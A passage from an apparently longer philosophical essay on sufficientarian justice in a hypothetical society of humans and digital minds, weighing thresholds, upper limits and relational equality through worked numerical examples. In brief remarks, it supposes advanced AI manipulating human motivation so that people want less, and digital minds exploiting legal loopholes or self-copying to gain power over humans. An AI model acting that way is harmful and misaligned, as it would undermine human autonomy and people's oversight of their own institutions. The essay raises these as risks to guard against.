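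| Everyone, so as to equalise welfare | 4,000 | 5 | 5 | 500,500 |
| Humans only | 8,000 | 9 | 1 | 100,900 |

Dividing everything equally would have starved humans. Dividing only the surplus equally avoids this, but it gives each human just eight more units, which raises their resources by less than 1%. A stricter egalitarian about resources would give the whole surplus to the digital minds, because each human already holds 1,000 units and each digital mind only one.

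Only equal welfare makes a large difference to humans, giving them half the surplus, but it reduces total welfare by about 400,000 units. Dworkin's objection about expensive tastes also counts against it, since the humans already have enough.

If priority for the worse off applies only to the surplus, humans get nothing extra unless the weight γ is above roughly 3.14. A prioritarian needs the same weight to give humans enough without a threshold. With a lower γ, she would move resources from humans to digital minds if the threshold allowed it, so she has no reason to give humans more than the threshold requires.

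The negative thesis permits every row of the table, including the last, and would also permit one digital mind to take all 800,000 units. Some humans may like the thesis because they expect to be the ones with only just enough, but it would equally permit humans to live in luxury while keeping every digital mind at one unit.

In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, it seems absurd to worry about how fine wine is divided between the rich and the super-rich, which might suggest that inequality above the threshold doesn't matter. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, explains the reaction differently. Following Rawls, he holds that principles of justice apply where resources are moderately scarce, meaning that people can cooperate to their advantage but cannot satisfy everyone's demands. Resources are not scarce in this sense in a world whose remaining problem is which rich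 people should get the wine. In the worked example, however, the 800,000 units left after everyone has enough are still scarce, because a digital mind could turn any of them into more welfare.

### Leaving the surplus to another principle

Sufficientarians can avoid indifference to inequality above the threshold by accepting the shift thesis, which holds that our reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but don't disappear. Shields (2017) says sufficientarianism would look unpromising if the negative thesis were part of its definition. He defends several principles on which distribution still matters for its own sake after everyone has reached the threshold.

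In *How Thresholds Matter*, Axelsen and Shields (2025) distinguish the bounds of justice, meaning which claims it covers, from its demands. On the negative thesis, the threshold is one of these bounds, so a dispute about the 800,000 units is not about justice. On the shift thesis, it can still be about justice, but a different principle settles it.

The shift thesis does not determine which principle that is, since it is compatible with giving each human 1,000 units or 5,000. Hickey makes a similar general point that dropping the negative thesis only permits a sufficientarian to object to large gaps. To answer the critics, she has to explain what is wrong with those gaps.

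Vandamme thinks Shields's refusal to choose is a respectable position in its own right. An indifferent sufficientarian, such as Frankfurt, believes that inequalities among people who have enough are not unjust. An agnostic one does not know, or declines to say. The agnostic has a partial theory of justice, which identifies one kind of injustice and leaves room for others.

There are practical reasons for stopping at the threshold. Deprivation is urgent, more people are likely to accept a right to enough than a right to equality, and getting everyone to the threshold would already be a great achievement. Vandamme finds these reasons sensible but does not think they justify indifference to inequality above it. He also thinks we cannot postpone the question of the surplus until everyone has enough, because affluent societies already provide many services above any likely threshold.

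The practical case for agnosticism is much weaker in the society with digital minds. Poverty among humans may last for generations, so a theory that deals only with poverty would be useful for a long time. But the society in the example can give everyone enough with a fifth of its resources. It still has to allocate the other four fifths, and if it adopts no principle for doing so, the surplus will go to whoever is best placed to take it.

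Vandamme also suspects that some well-off people find the negative thesis attractive because they gain from the inequalities it permits, perhaps without realising it. Crisp, conversely, suspects that people object to harmless inequalities out of envy. Vandamme replies that a judgement can be correct even if envy prompted it. Both suspicions would apply to humans whom digital minds had overtaken. Someone who accepted the negative thesis while rich, and began to see the appeal of equal welfare only after becoming one of the worse off, should probably distrust at least one of those opinions.

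### Higher thresholds

Another way to avoid indifference is to add thresholds. Huseby proposed a minimal threshold, at which people's basic needs are met, and a maximal one, at which they are content. Deveaux explains that people below the maximal threshold have absolute priority over those above it, and that within this group, people below the minimal threshold have strong priority. Benbaji also uses several levels, and Nielsen's *Spheres, Capabilities, and Thresholds* (2025) combines multiple thresholds with a list of eight spheres of capability.

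A second threshold could help the humans in the example. Bringing everyone to a welfare level of L takes 200,000 × L units, half of it for the humans. If contentment requires a level of 3, the society can bring everyone there with 600,000 units, and each human gets 3,000. The highest level it can bring everyone to is 5, which is the outcome that equal welfare recommends. But this protection weakens as the number of digital minds grows. With 800,000 digital minds instead of 100,000, bringing everyone to L would take 900,000 × L units, and the society could not bring everyone even to 1.2.

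Huseby has since suggested a more radical revision, which Hickey describes. The positive thesis would apply at one level and the negative thesis at another, possibly much higher one. Justice would still matter for people who merely had enough, and would stop mattering only at the higher level.

This avoids Casal's objection in most ordinary cases, but it leaves open how to divide resources between the two levels. Suppose the higher level is 20. Nobody in the example can reach it without others being left behind, and the digital minds reach only 9 even if they get the whole surplus. Everyone is then below 20, so giving priority to people below 20 favours nobody. The society still has to choose between total welfare, equality and priority within the range from 1 to 20, and maximising total welfare would again give the humans nothing extra.

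### An upper limit on holdings

Ingrid Robeyns introduced limitarianism in 2017 as the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of some goods. Hickey argues that sufficientarians should accept such a limit as well as a threshold. They could then object to the gap between a person who barely has enough and a millionaire without objecting to the gap between two people on comfortable incomes. The limit would also help to explain who has to pay for bringing people up to the threshold. Sufficientarians already need to defend one non-arbitrary line, so having to defend a second should not trouble them much.

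Hickey adds a tentative argument that sufficientarians must accept some limit. If 10 people share 30 units and each is entitled to two, nobody can rightfully have more than 12, which is their own two plus the 10 left over. He accepts that the proper limit might be much lower, but the argument alone supports only this weak limit. In the worked example, a single digital mind could hold 800,001 units under it.

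The arguments for a stricter limit are less persuasive in the society with digital minds than among humans. The first of the two main arguments Hickey describes is that the very rich could meet other people's urgent needs while giving up only much less important things. This argument no longer applies once everyone has enough, and Robeyns proposed limitarianism for an unjust world in which many people do not have enough.

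The argument also assumes that resources above a certain level add little of importance to a life, which is probably true of humans. But a digital mind that spends its ninth unit of resources on running faster might gain as much from it as from its first. Taking that unit away would then deprive the mind of more than a luxury, even if the mind were far above the threshold.

The society would also have to set the limit in terms of welfare or set a different one for each kind of being. A limit of 500 units per individual would prevent every human from having enough, while allowing a digital mind 500 times what it needs. A welfare limit of 3 for everyone would leave 400,000 units that nobody could use, and the levelling-down objection would return.

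However, there might be a good reason to leave some resources unused. Casal defends what she calls Conservationist Sufficiency, the view that our needs can justify damaging the environment, but only until everyone has enough. If the units in the example came from burning fuel or clearing forests, not producing 400,000 of them would benefit animals and future people. Casal also mentions the possible view that humans should have enough and other species should have the rest. If we counted digital minds as another species, this view would give the same result as dividing the surplus according to total welfare.

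The second argument for a limit is that rich people can convert their money into political power through lobbying, campaign spending and control of the media. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being poor, and it raises the most serious difficulty for the negative thesis.

### When a gap leaves people without enough

Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, think equality is mainly about relationships in which nobody dominates or looks down on anybody else. Deveaux says that Anderson and Debra Satz accept that justice requires enough rather than equal amounts, but deny that we can work out what is enough without looking at what others have.

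Satz's argument concerns positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. A school may teach its pupils to read and count well, but if other schools prepare their pupils much better, its pupils may still be unable to compete for university places or take part in politics as equals. The more competitive a good is, the closer "enough" comes to an equal share. Hickey's example is voting, where one vote is clearly not enough if other people have ten.

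A sufficientarian can accept all this without giving up the negative thesis. Axelsen and Nielsen argue that status, political freedom and the social basis of self-respect have strong positional aspects, so a large inequality in one of them can leave a person with too little in absolute terms. Deveaux thinks this reply obscures the relations of power that make such inequalities harmful. That may be a fair criticism of how Axelsen and Nielsen describe the problem, but it makes little practical difference in these cases, because both views would support reducing the inequality.

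Deveaux also argues that inequality harms people who are not poor. Her best evidence comes from the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. The first began in 1967 and had more than 18,000 participants. Men in the lowest grades had three times the heart disease rate of men in the highest, and a large difference remained after researchers controlled for age, smoking and obesity. Poverty could not explain this difference, because everyone had a secure income well above the poverty line. The researchers attributed it to chronic stress and a lack of control over one's work.

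The studies therefore provide stronger evidence about rank than about money. Deveaux answers that low status and little control at work are part of high inequality in capitalist societies, so treating them as separate causes is misleading. Her evidence that whole countries become less healthy when incomes are more unequal is weaker, and she reports that critics have accused the best-known proponents of this claim of choosing countries that fit their theory.

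Nobody has studied humans who live alongside richer digital minds, and the results might not carry over. A clerk who has to obey a digital manager and cannot influence her own work is in much the same position as the lower grades in Whitehall. The comparison does not apply to a clerk who only knows that minds in a distant data centre are much happier than she is, even if the gap in welfare is far larger.

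Political power is a greater concern. If the digital minds get the whole surplus, humans have no spare wealth to spend on influence, even though they hold 10% of the society's resources and make up only 0.1% of its population. Each human needs all of her 1,000 units to have enough, so anything she spends on a lawyer or a political campaign reduces what she can spend on food and shelter. The digital minds have 800,000 units to spare. Equal shares of the surplus would give the humans 0.1% of this spare wealth, and equal welfare would give them half.

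If each individual had one vote, humans would have 100 of the 100,100 votes, so even equal welfare would not give them much political protection. Among humans, voting is the usual example of a case where having enough means having an equal share, but an equal vote can become nearly worthless in a society whose digital members can copy themselves. Neither a limit on wealth nor a more equal division of the surplus would solve this problem. Humans would need some protection that did not depend on their numbers.

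### How large a gap a sufficientarian can accept

The size of the acceptable gap depends on how much the digital minds' prosperity raises what a human needs. Suppose that for each unit of welfare the digital minds have above the threshold, a human needs k extra units of resources to go on having enough. She might need them because rents have risen, or because she has to pay for faster software to protect her interests in court. If each digital mind has x units of welfare above the threshold, each human needs 1,000 + kx units, and the society's resources are just used up when

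100 × (1,000 + kx) + 100,000 × (1 + x) = 1,000,000.

This simplifies to x = 8,000 / (1,000 + k), which gives the largest surplus each digital mind can have without leaving any human short.

| k | Units each human needs | Units per digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,079 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1,727 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 9,000 | 8,200 | 1.8 |

The humans have exactly enough in every row, since the extra units only offset the effects of the gap. When k is 1,000, a sufficientarian divides resources just as someone who wants equal welfare would, although she doesn't value equality. When k is higher, she gives humans more than the egalitarian would.

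The assumption that a human's needs rise in a straight line is crude, and nobody knows what k would be, but it would depend partly on how much digital minds deal with humans and how they use their surplus. Casal notes that inequality between distant generations is less likely to lead to domination, exploitation or crime, and that it seems odd to care whether people in another galaxy are better off than we are. Digital minds that had their own energy supply and rarely dealt with humans would be in a similar position. If they used their surplus for private pleasures, k would be close to zero, and a sufficientarian could accept a gap of 9 to 1 or 9,000 to 1.

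The case would be quite different if digital minds shared a government, a housing market and a legal system with humans. Much of what they might buy would be positional, even if they did not want power over anyone. For example, a mind that bought extra running speed to enjoy more subjective years could also use it to negotiate, trade and sue faster than any human.

Frankfurt would protect the things that inequality threatens instead of reducing inequality. A society could ban campaign spending or reserve land for humans, and so lower k directly. This might take far fewer resources, since keeping 100 humans at the threshold takes about 72,700 units more when k is 100 than when k is zero. Deveaux doubts that the harms of inequality are so easy to separate from inequality itself, because they persist in unequal societies whatever else those societies do. Her doubt seems reasonable here too,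 since rich minds that think thousands of times faster than legislators would be good at finding loopholes. A cautious sufficientarian might therefore want both the rules and less inequality. *So distribution should undo excess, And each man have enough* similarly combines a sufficientarian floor with a limitarian ceiling, leaving a "corridor" of legitimate inequality between them.

Some people will still object to the gap when k is zero. Harting, in *Distributive sufficiency, inequality-blindness and disrespectful treatment*, suggests that if the charge of indifference gets its force from how people relate to one another and not from how much they have, sufficientarians can answer it in several ways. One possibility is relational sufficientarianism, the view that people must relate to one another "as sufficients". Nielsen and Bengtson (2023), who use this name for the view in *Relational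 Justice*, argue that relational theorists should combine it with relational egalitarianism.

The bill for the dam tests the limits of such answers. If a state charged the humans out of contempt, a relational sufficientarian could condemn it for treating them badly. But suppose officials charge them only because this reduces welfare by 50 units instead of 50,000, and the humans keep enough resources, influence and respect. Anyone who still finds the bill unfair thinks that the worse off should not pay merely because it is efficient. That view requires a principle of equality or priority above the threshold, and anyone who holds it would have to decide how much welfare to give up for it.

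## Where the threshold lies

We have so far stipulated that 1,000 units are enough for a human. The kind of life that counts as enough determines how much a guarantee benefits humans and how much it leaves for digital minds. If enough meant only survival, and 500 units kept a human alive, the 100 humans would need a twentieth of the society's million units. If enough meant a life ten times as good as the one 1,000 units provide, they would need all of them.

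Drawing on Casal, Axelsen and Nielsen explain in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* why high and low thresholds have opposite weaknesses. A low threshold is clearly urgent to reach, but it is hard to see why inequality above it should not matter. It is more plausible that inequality doesn't matter above a high threshold, but then it is hard to see why everyone must reach that threshold before anything else happens.

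### From subsistence to central capabilities

The lowest candidate is subsistence, meaning the food, water, shelter and medicine that keep a person alive. The reason to choose it is that someone who lacks these things urgently needs them and can do little else until she has them. *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?* (Hiebert 2015) begins with a threshold of roughly this kind, the extreme poverty line of $1.25 a day, which just over a billion people lived below in 2011.

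A guarantee of subsistence would prevent humans from starving while digital minds prosper. But it would allow a society to keep every human in a dormitory, on nutrient paste, with nothing to do. Frankfurt would not have accepted this, because he thought having enough meant more than survival.

Some sufficientarians set the line at basic needs or basic rights, which can include more than survival. Benbaji argues that any list of basic needs will leave out things that matter greatly to some people and include things that others don't need. For example, a scholar might rather have a bigger library than live another two or three weeks, and a disabled person who reasonably doesn't care about getting around doesn't need help to do it.

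Crisp raises a different objection by imagining a society of very wealthy people and a very poor group whose needs are all met. He thinks compassion still favours some transfers to the poor, even if they would spend the money on things nobody could call needs. Humans who were guaranteed only what they need would be in the poor group's position. They would have housing and medical care, but might never be able to afford a holiday.

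Nussbaum sets the threshold higher, at the capabilities a person needs to live with human dignity. She bases this on Aristotle's idea that there is a characteristically human way of living. Eating just to survive may be enough for an animal, but a human being should be able to eat in a way compatible with dignity. The dormitory would fail this test because her list of capabilities also includes play, practical reason and relationships with others.

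Axelsen and Nielsen set the threshold at what they call freedom from duress, "the freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life". In *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* they sort central capabilities into three categories. The first covers bodily needs such as nourishment, health and shelter. The second covers what people need to choose and pursue their own aims, such as critical thinking, skills and work. The third covers social life, including political freedom, fair trade with others and not being dominated. Like Nussbaum, they think these capabilities are incommensurable, so a state couldn't make up for taking away someone's vote by giving her better health care.

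A threshold defined by essential capabilities would give humans much more than subsistence, but money may not be able to buy all of them. Suppose digital minds do every job better and more cheaply than humans, and each human receives a generous stipend. A human could then be healthy, educated and comfortable, but nobody would hire her. If the capability to work is essential, she would not have enough, however large her stipend. Society would have to reserve some jobs for humans, or decide that work matters only because it usually provides income, purpose and respect, which people might get in other ways.

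### Contentment

For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with what he has. Hiebert takes this contentment to mean that more money would not make the person significantly less unhappy and that he has no active interest in getting more. Frankfurt's idea of a good life is fairly comfortable but not extravagant. In *On Inequality*, he says the very rich have far more than they need for "active, productive, and comfortable lives", and compares them to gluttons.

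Setting the threshold at contentment helps explain why inequality above it might not matter, because a contented person seems to have a weaker claim to more. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* points out that contentment is worse at explaining why everyone must reach the threshold, since it is hard to believe that justice critically requires that nobody be discontented.

Some people are also content too easily, while others are too hard to satisfy. Hiebert notes that plenty of middle-class North Americans are never satisfied and that many millionaires still want more. She also reports Casal's example of a person far below the poverty line who has stopped trying to get more because she thinks she has no chance. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* makes a similar criticism and describes Frankfurt's answer. Frankfurt doubts that such adaptation is a significant problem, because if someone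 wants less than she could reasonably want, less is enough for her.

Frankfurt counts people as having enough if they are content with what they have or could reasonably be content with it. This standard counts millionaires who want more as having enough, but it also counts a person who has given up and is content with too little.

Setting the threshold at contentment is especially dangerous for humans who live alongside much more capable minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that advanced AI will be able to persuade humans easily and that neurological technologies will allow fairly precise control of human motivation. A society that owed humans only contentment could save resources by making them want less. We could rule this out by requiring that people be content for good reasons and without manipulation, but then we would need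 an independent account of what people have good reason to want. A list of capabilities is one obvious way to provide it.

### More than one threshold

Huseby combines the strengths of a low threshold and a high one. Setting the minimal threshold at basic needs explains why reaching it is urgent, and setting the maximal one at contentment explains why inequality above it may not matter. Together they would protect a human against hunger and also give her a claim to a satisfying life.

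The difficulty comes from the absolute priority that Huseby gives to people below the maximal threshold. Suppose every human has a home, good health and friends, but one of them will not be content until she has a slightly larger garden. Enlarging her garden would take priority over any gain to a billion contented digital minds. The minimal threshold makes no difference because nobody is below it.

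Benbaji avoids this by setting several thresholds and giving none absolute priority. The lowest is the threshold of personhood, below which someone loses the mental capacities that make her a person. Suppose this threshold is at −30 on a scale of welfare. One person will fall from −30 to −31 without some resource, and another could use it to rise from −25 to −20. Benbaji thinks most of us would help the first, although the second would gain more.

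The next threshold separates pain from its absence. If a pill could either spare one person a painful experience worth −1 or give another person a pleasure worth 10, Benbaji would give it to the person in pain. He connects this threshold to poverty, counting a person as poor if we can predict that a lack of material resources will fill her life with pain and frustration. His highest threshold is luxury, where any small benefit would go towards things like another vacation or better wine.

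This would give humans several levels of protection. They would have the strongest claim if they were about to lose their status as persons, a weaker one if they were poor, and some priority over beings above the luxury threshold until they reached it themselves. Benbaji also holds that the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it, which limits what large numbers can justify. He imagines 100,000 young people who will die in two days. A medicine could cure one of them or give all of them a very pleasant day. He would cure the one, even though the pleasant day would produce more total welfare.

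But the same principle can count against humans. In another of Benbaji's examples, we can give very good chocolate either to a large group of badly off people, who would each gain a small pleasure, or to a great artist whose life is already very good and whom the chocolate would inspire to paint something like the Sistine Chapel. Benbaji thinks the artist's benefit might be large enough to take priority. By the same reasoning, a digital mind might take priority over poor humans if it would benefit enormously from resources that would only slightly improve their lives.

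Hiebert criticises the personhood threshold in particular, because Benbaji assumes that someone who loses personhood no longer has a life worth living. This seems to imply that people who develop severe mental disabilities have lives not worth living. She also doubts that poverty ever takes away personhood, because even very poor people can love others, belong to communities and have spiritual lives. More generally, she worries that defending several thresholds may be even harder than defending one.

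### Eighty good years

Crisp wonders whether his Beverly Hills example relies on too narrow an idea of how good a life can be. An impartial spectator who knew that the universe contained trillions of beings much better off than anyone on Earth might set the threshold for compassion much higher. Crisp finds this hard to settle, but he suspects that about eighty good years on Earth is enough for any being, and probably more than enough. A guarantee at this level would give humans a better life than most people in history have had, but nothing close to the best life that technology might allow.

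One objection to Crisp's principle comes from a case he imagines, with a contented dog at a welfare level of 3 and 1,000 humans at 6 who are in considerable pain. We can relieve the humans' pain and raise them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits and raise it to 4. If the threshold is 5, the principle favours the biscuits, because only the dog is below it. The same problem arises if the threshold is eighty years of high-quality life, which a dog will never have. A drug that gave ten more healthy years to millions of people who had already had eighty good ones would have lower priority than the dog's biscuits.

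Crisp is prepared to take this result seriously. He also mentions the alternative of measuring what Jeff McMahan calls fortune, which is how well an individual is doing compared with some appropriate standard. The standard depends partly on what lives are possible for someone with those psychological capacities. A contented dog is then not unfortunate, because its life could hardly have gone better. Benbaji answers more simply that benefits to humans are usually much larger than benefits to animals, and that a theory without absolute priority can take this into account.

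Another difficult case is an 85-year-old woman with a fatal but painless illness. Crisp thinks both a person's whole life and her present condition matter. For example, he thinks we should relieve the pain of a dying rich person rather than slightly improve the life of someone much poorer. But the 85-year-old is not in pain, and her life has already been long and good, so it is unclear why she would have a special claim to a cure.

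Benbaji thinks such people do have a claim. He imagines that Jones and Smith have led equally long and happy lives and now need a life-saving treatment. He says it would be odd to call an extra period of good life a luxury, and that needing the treatment makes them badly off now, however good their lives have been. Crisp and Benbaji may not disagree much about humans today, but their difference could become very important if technology allowed people to live for centuries.

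### A fantastically good life or a share of the universe

Bostrom and Shulman consider a future in which advanced AI has made civilisation enormously richer. They think all of humanity should receive a significant part of the benefit, and suggest three minimal levels. They describe the cases for them as plausible but "decreasingly strong":

- Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" development, which means gaining capacities far beyond those of humans.
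- Everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
- Humanity as it exists at the time should control a significant fraction of accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

They offer these tentatively and say they are not ready to endorse their propositions officially. Elsewhere they describe how good human lives could become, with perfect health, extreme longevity, superhappiness, cognitive enhancement and great wealth. People who uploaded their minds to computers could also think many times faster.

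If each of about 8 billion people had a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the total, together they would have 8 × 10⁻⁶ of it, or 0.0008%. If they instead shared 10% equally, each would have 12,500 times as much. The table compares the three levels and what they would mean for the society in the worked example.

| Minimal level | Part of all resources that 8 billion people would receive | Units per human in the worked example |
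|---|---|---|
| A fantastically good life | Whatever such lives take | 5,000, if such a life has a welfare level of 5 |
| A quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 0.000000001 |
| 10% for humanity | 10% | 1,000, if humans share it equally |

Of the three levels, only the fantastically good life is a threshold of welfare. The other two are shares, and whether a share is enough depends on how much there is to divide. If the accessible universe contained a billion trillion stars, a quadrillionth of it would be a million stars, far more than a human would need to live well. In the society with a million units, the same share would leave her with almost nothing.

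In the worked example, the 10% share happens to give each human exactly the 1,000 units she needs. With only 500,000 units, the society could still give every human and digital mind enough by using 200,000 of them, but a 10% share would give each human only half of what she needed. With ten million units, a 10% share would give each human ten times what she needed. If the number of humans doubled, giving each one a quadrillionth would double humanity's total, whereas a fixed 10% share would halve what each person had.

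The advantage of a share is that nobody has to decide what a good life is, which could make it easier to agree on.

A fantastically good life is a reasonable minimum for a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, but it is a poor general definition of "enough". Nobody who has ever lived would have had enough by this standard, so it can't explain why relieving hunger is more urgent than providing superhappiness. In the worked example, giving every human such a life would take half of all resources if it meant a welfare level of 5, and all of them if it meant a level of 10.

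The posthuman option could greatly reduce the resources the guarantee requires. If an uploaded human gained as much from each unit as a digital mind does, she could reach a welfare level of 5 with 5 units instead of 5,000. A society might then be tempted to offer a fantastically good life only to humans who agreed to upload. Bostrom and Shulman say people should have the option of posthuman development in addition to a fantastically good life, so pressuring people to upload would not satisfy their proposal.

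### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Arneson's objection to drawing any line across a smooth scale of welfare, even "a broad thick line", includes two charges. A threshold is vague if it has no exact location, and arbitrary if there is no good reason to put it roughly where it is. There is no exact minute at which evening becomes night, but it is not arbitrary to say that midnight is night.

Benbaji compares "badly off" with "tall". If we know everyone's height, we know everything there is to know about who is tall, and where we start using the word is a matter of convention. Prioritarians think "badly off" works the same way. They care about how well off a person is, and "badly off" is only a rough label for the lower part of the scale.

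In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji argues that some differences in welfare, unlike differences in height, are ones we overlook when we translate them into numbers. A fall from −30 to −31 looks the same as any other loss of one unit, but if that fall means losing one's status as a person, it does not seem small. He accepts that the line between persons and non-persons may have a very wide grey area, but thinks the line is still real.

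A threshold can be defended against the charge of arbitrariness where it marks a real change in a person's condition. This defense works for subsistence, because there is an important difference between having enough food to live and not having it, and it works fairly well for pain. It is much less convincing for eighty years of high-quality life, since someone who dies at 78 does not seem to be in a different moral category from someone who dies at 82. A fantastically good life has no obvious lower boundary. The charge of arbitrariness therefore becomes stronger as the threshold rises.

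Benbaji describes a related problem for Crisp. If one person is only just above the threshold and another lives in bliss, it seems wrong to give the first no priority. Crisp can reply that the threshold must be higher than we thought. But if we raise it far enough to avoid such examples, people just below it will be doing very well, and giving them absolute priority becomes implausible.

A guarantee for humans faces this problem because protecting them from huge numbers of digital minds seems to require giving them nearly absolute priority. The most defensible version would probably set a fairly low threshold, such as central capabilities, and use another principle to distribute resources above it. Someone could still argue for guaranteeing humans a fantastically good life, but she would have to allow other considerations to outweigh that guarantee.

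Nielsen (2017) defends sufficientarianism but says its supporters may need to explain further how to set the threshold. Hiebert concludes that no threshold is both principled and precise enough to support sufficientarianism as a theory. She still thinks thresholds are useful in practice because they give policymakers clear guidance and measurable targets.

A practical threshold can be reasonable even if its exact location is a convention. Countries need a voting age, and no argument shows that it must be exactly 18, but setting it at 5 or 50 would be foolish. A society could decide how much is enough for humans in the same way.

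A vague threshold would also not be much of a burden while there were few humans. Suppose nobody can say whether a human needs 800 units or 1,200. If the society gives each human 1,200 to be safe, it uses 40,000 more units than it would at 800, and each digital mind gets 8.8 units instead of 9.2. The burden would be much greater if humans were a large part of the population or if everyone were close to the threshold.

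### Whether the threshold should rise

New technology can change what society owes people without changing the threshold. A child who developed type 1 diabetes in 1900 almost always died within a few years. Her life was much too short by any plausible standard, but nobody could prevent her death. After doctors began to use insulin in 1922, the same standard required giving it to children like her. If a treatment prevents pain, disease or early death, a fixed idea of a good life is often enough to explain why people should have it.

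People who would have had enough in the past may have too little now because much better lives have become possible. New Rambler Review says that sufficiency is relative, and calls this a deeper problem for anyone who offers it as a rival to equality. According to *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, Sen rejected a "fixed forever" list of capabilities because it would deny that our understanding can improve, and because people should be able to decide through public debate what belongs on it. McMahan's idea of fortune would also allow the standard to rise if new technology made better lives possible for beings with human capacities.

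The threshold could rise automatically if it were tied to how well others live. The European Union similarly counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. In the worked example, almost everyone is a digital mind, so the median individual is one too. If every human were guaranteed 60% of the welfare of a digital mind, each human would get 3,750 units of resources and each digital mind 6.25. The humans would receive 37.5% of all resources, and would receive more whenever the digital minds prospered.

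A purely relative threshold can also be too low. With 800,000 digital minds instead of 100,000, the same rule would give each digital mind a welfare level of about 1.16 and each human about 0.70. The humans would not have enough in absolute terms, even though the society could have given everyone enough. A relative threshold would therefore also need an absolute minimum.

It seems better to base the threshold on what technology makes possible for humans than on how well digital minds are doing. Very long life is the most important example. Suppose eighty years of decent human life cost 1,000 units, or 12.5 units a year. At that annual cost, 800 years would take 10,000 units, and 100 such lives would use all of the society's 1 million units. If technology reduced the cost to 2 units a year, 800 years would take 1,600 units. Whether the society could afford to count long life as part of having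 enough would therefore depend on the annual cost of living as well as the cost of stopping ageing.

A high threshold would be much more demanding if people below it had absolute priority, since a society could then have to spend its whole surplus on reducing the risk that someone falls short. Widerquist argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010) that rare diseases and accidents would turn the minimum into a maximum for everyone. Relatively few misfortunes push people below a subsistence threshold. But if having enough meant living for 800 years, nearly every fatal accident would leave someone short, and digital minds could end up with one unit each.

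Keeping the threshold fixed avoids this, but it could leave humans without very valuable benefits that take few resources to provide. Suppose a society guarantees eighty years of life at the standard of a comfortable person today, which takes 1,000 units, and someone later discovers a treatment that prevents ageing and takes a total of 500 units per human. Treating all 100 humans would take 50,000 units, and each digital mind's welfare would fall from 9 to 8.5. The guarantee would not entitle any human to the treatment. Humans would live as well as fortunate people do now and then die of old age, while digital minds might live for thousands of subjective years.

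A fixed guarantee could also become outdated. In 1800, a list of what every person should have might have included bread, coal and a dry bed, but not vaccines, electricity or secondary education. A guarantee of specific goods would become outdated faster than one that described a level of welfare or a set of capabilities. A guarantee of a fixed quantity of resources could lose value if prices rose.

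The choice of threshold matters more if the society makes the guarantee permanent. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, for example by enforcing a constitution indefinitely. They advise against making too many specific permanent choices early on and recommend leaving room for careful reflection. A society could follow this advice by making a minimum permanent and letting later generations raise it.

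A society that guaranteed humans enough would also need to decide who could raise the threshold. If only humans could, they might keep adding luxuries, but if everyone had a vote, the far more numerous digital minds could refuse every increase. A rule about what justifies an increase would give some protection against both. For example, the threshold might rise to cover technologies like insulin, which can remove something we already recognise as a serious deprivation, such as pain, disease or early death, but not technologies that only create new pleasures, such as superhappiness.

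Very long life would still be a hard case, because people disagree about whether dying at eighty is a deprivation. If Crisp is right that eighty good years are enough, humans would have no special claim to live longer. Benbaji holds that needing a life-saving treatment makes a person badly off however long she has lived. On that view, her claim would return each time she fell ill, with no natural upper limit. A society that accepted this would probably have to cap its spending on each human's survival, and the cap would depend on available resources as well as human needs.

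## Whether digital minds are owed enough too

The worked example has so far assumed that each digital mind should get the one unit it needs to have enough. A guarantee that covered only humans would permit giving each of the 100 humans 10,000 units and the 100,000 digital minds nothing. Whether this would be unjust depends on why a human has a claim to enough, and whether the same reason applies to a digital mind.

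### Two principles of non-discrimination

Shulman and Bostrom put forward two principles that Bostrom had published with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2014. Both apply to beings with the same conscious experience and the same functionality, meaning roughly that they process information and behave in the same way. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, such beings have the same moral status even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status even if one grew in a womb and the other was manufactured.

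The clearest case is a human emulation. Suppose researchers scan Alice's brain in such detail that a computer running the scan thinks, feels and makes plans exactly as she does. A sufficientarian who accepts the two principles can then argue as follows:

1. Alice has a claim to enough because she matters morally and because having too little would make her life bad.
2. The emulation differs from Alice only in what it is made of and how it came into existence, so it matters as much as she does.
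3. Having too little would make its life bad in the same way.
4. So the emulation has the same claim to enough.

People who think computers cannot be conscious can accept both principles and still reject the second step, because they deny that the emulation shares Alice's experience. Other sufficientarians have little basis for rejecting it. Frankfurt thought a destitute person's claim comes from how bad her life is, and nothing in his argument depends on her species. Because the claim is to the same kind of life rather than the same resources, society owes the emulation one unit if it can live as well on that as Alice does on 1,000.

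Bostrom and Shulman mention two theories that might allow exceptions. Mary Anne Warren held that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so a baby or a pet may count for more than its mental abilities alone would suggest. Kagan holds that a human with a severe cognitive disability has higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced her could easily have produced someone with typical human faculties. Neither theory would lower the emulation's status. Warren thought the right psychological capacities are sufficient for moral status, so relationships can only add to it. Kagan's reasoning would also protect a digital mind that a software fault had left disabled.

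Beings with equal status can still have different claims. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, for example, that a life-saving treatment should perhaps go to a younger patient, who will benefit more. Parents also have special obligations to their own children, and a state might limit the political power of illegally made copies to discourage people from making more. These are reasons to give one being more than another or to protect it differently, but they do not obviously justify leaving a being of equal status without enough when there is plenty for everyone.

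Most digital minds will probably not be duplicates of any human, and the two principles do not settle their status. Shulman and Bostrom warn that we must therefore apply the principles to them carefully. We also need an account of what would be enough for a being unlike us.

### Four possible guarantees

A society could decide whom to cover, and at what level, in at least four ways:

- **One level for all.** Every being should reach the same level of welfare.
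- **A level for each kind.** Every being should have enough for a being of its kind.
- **Contentment.** Every being should have what would make it content.
- **Humans only.** Every human should have enough, and digital minds have no claim.

The table shows what each guarantee would provide for five digital minds.

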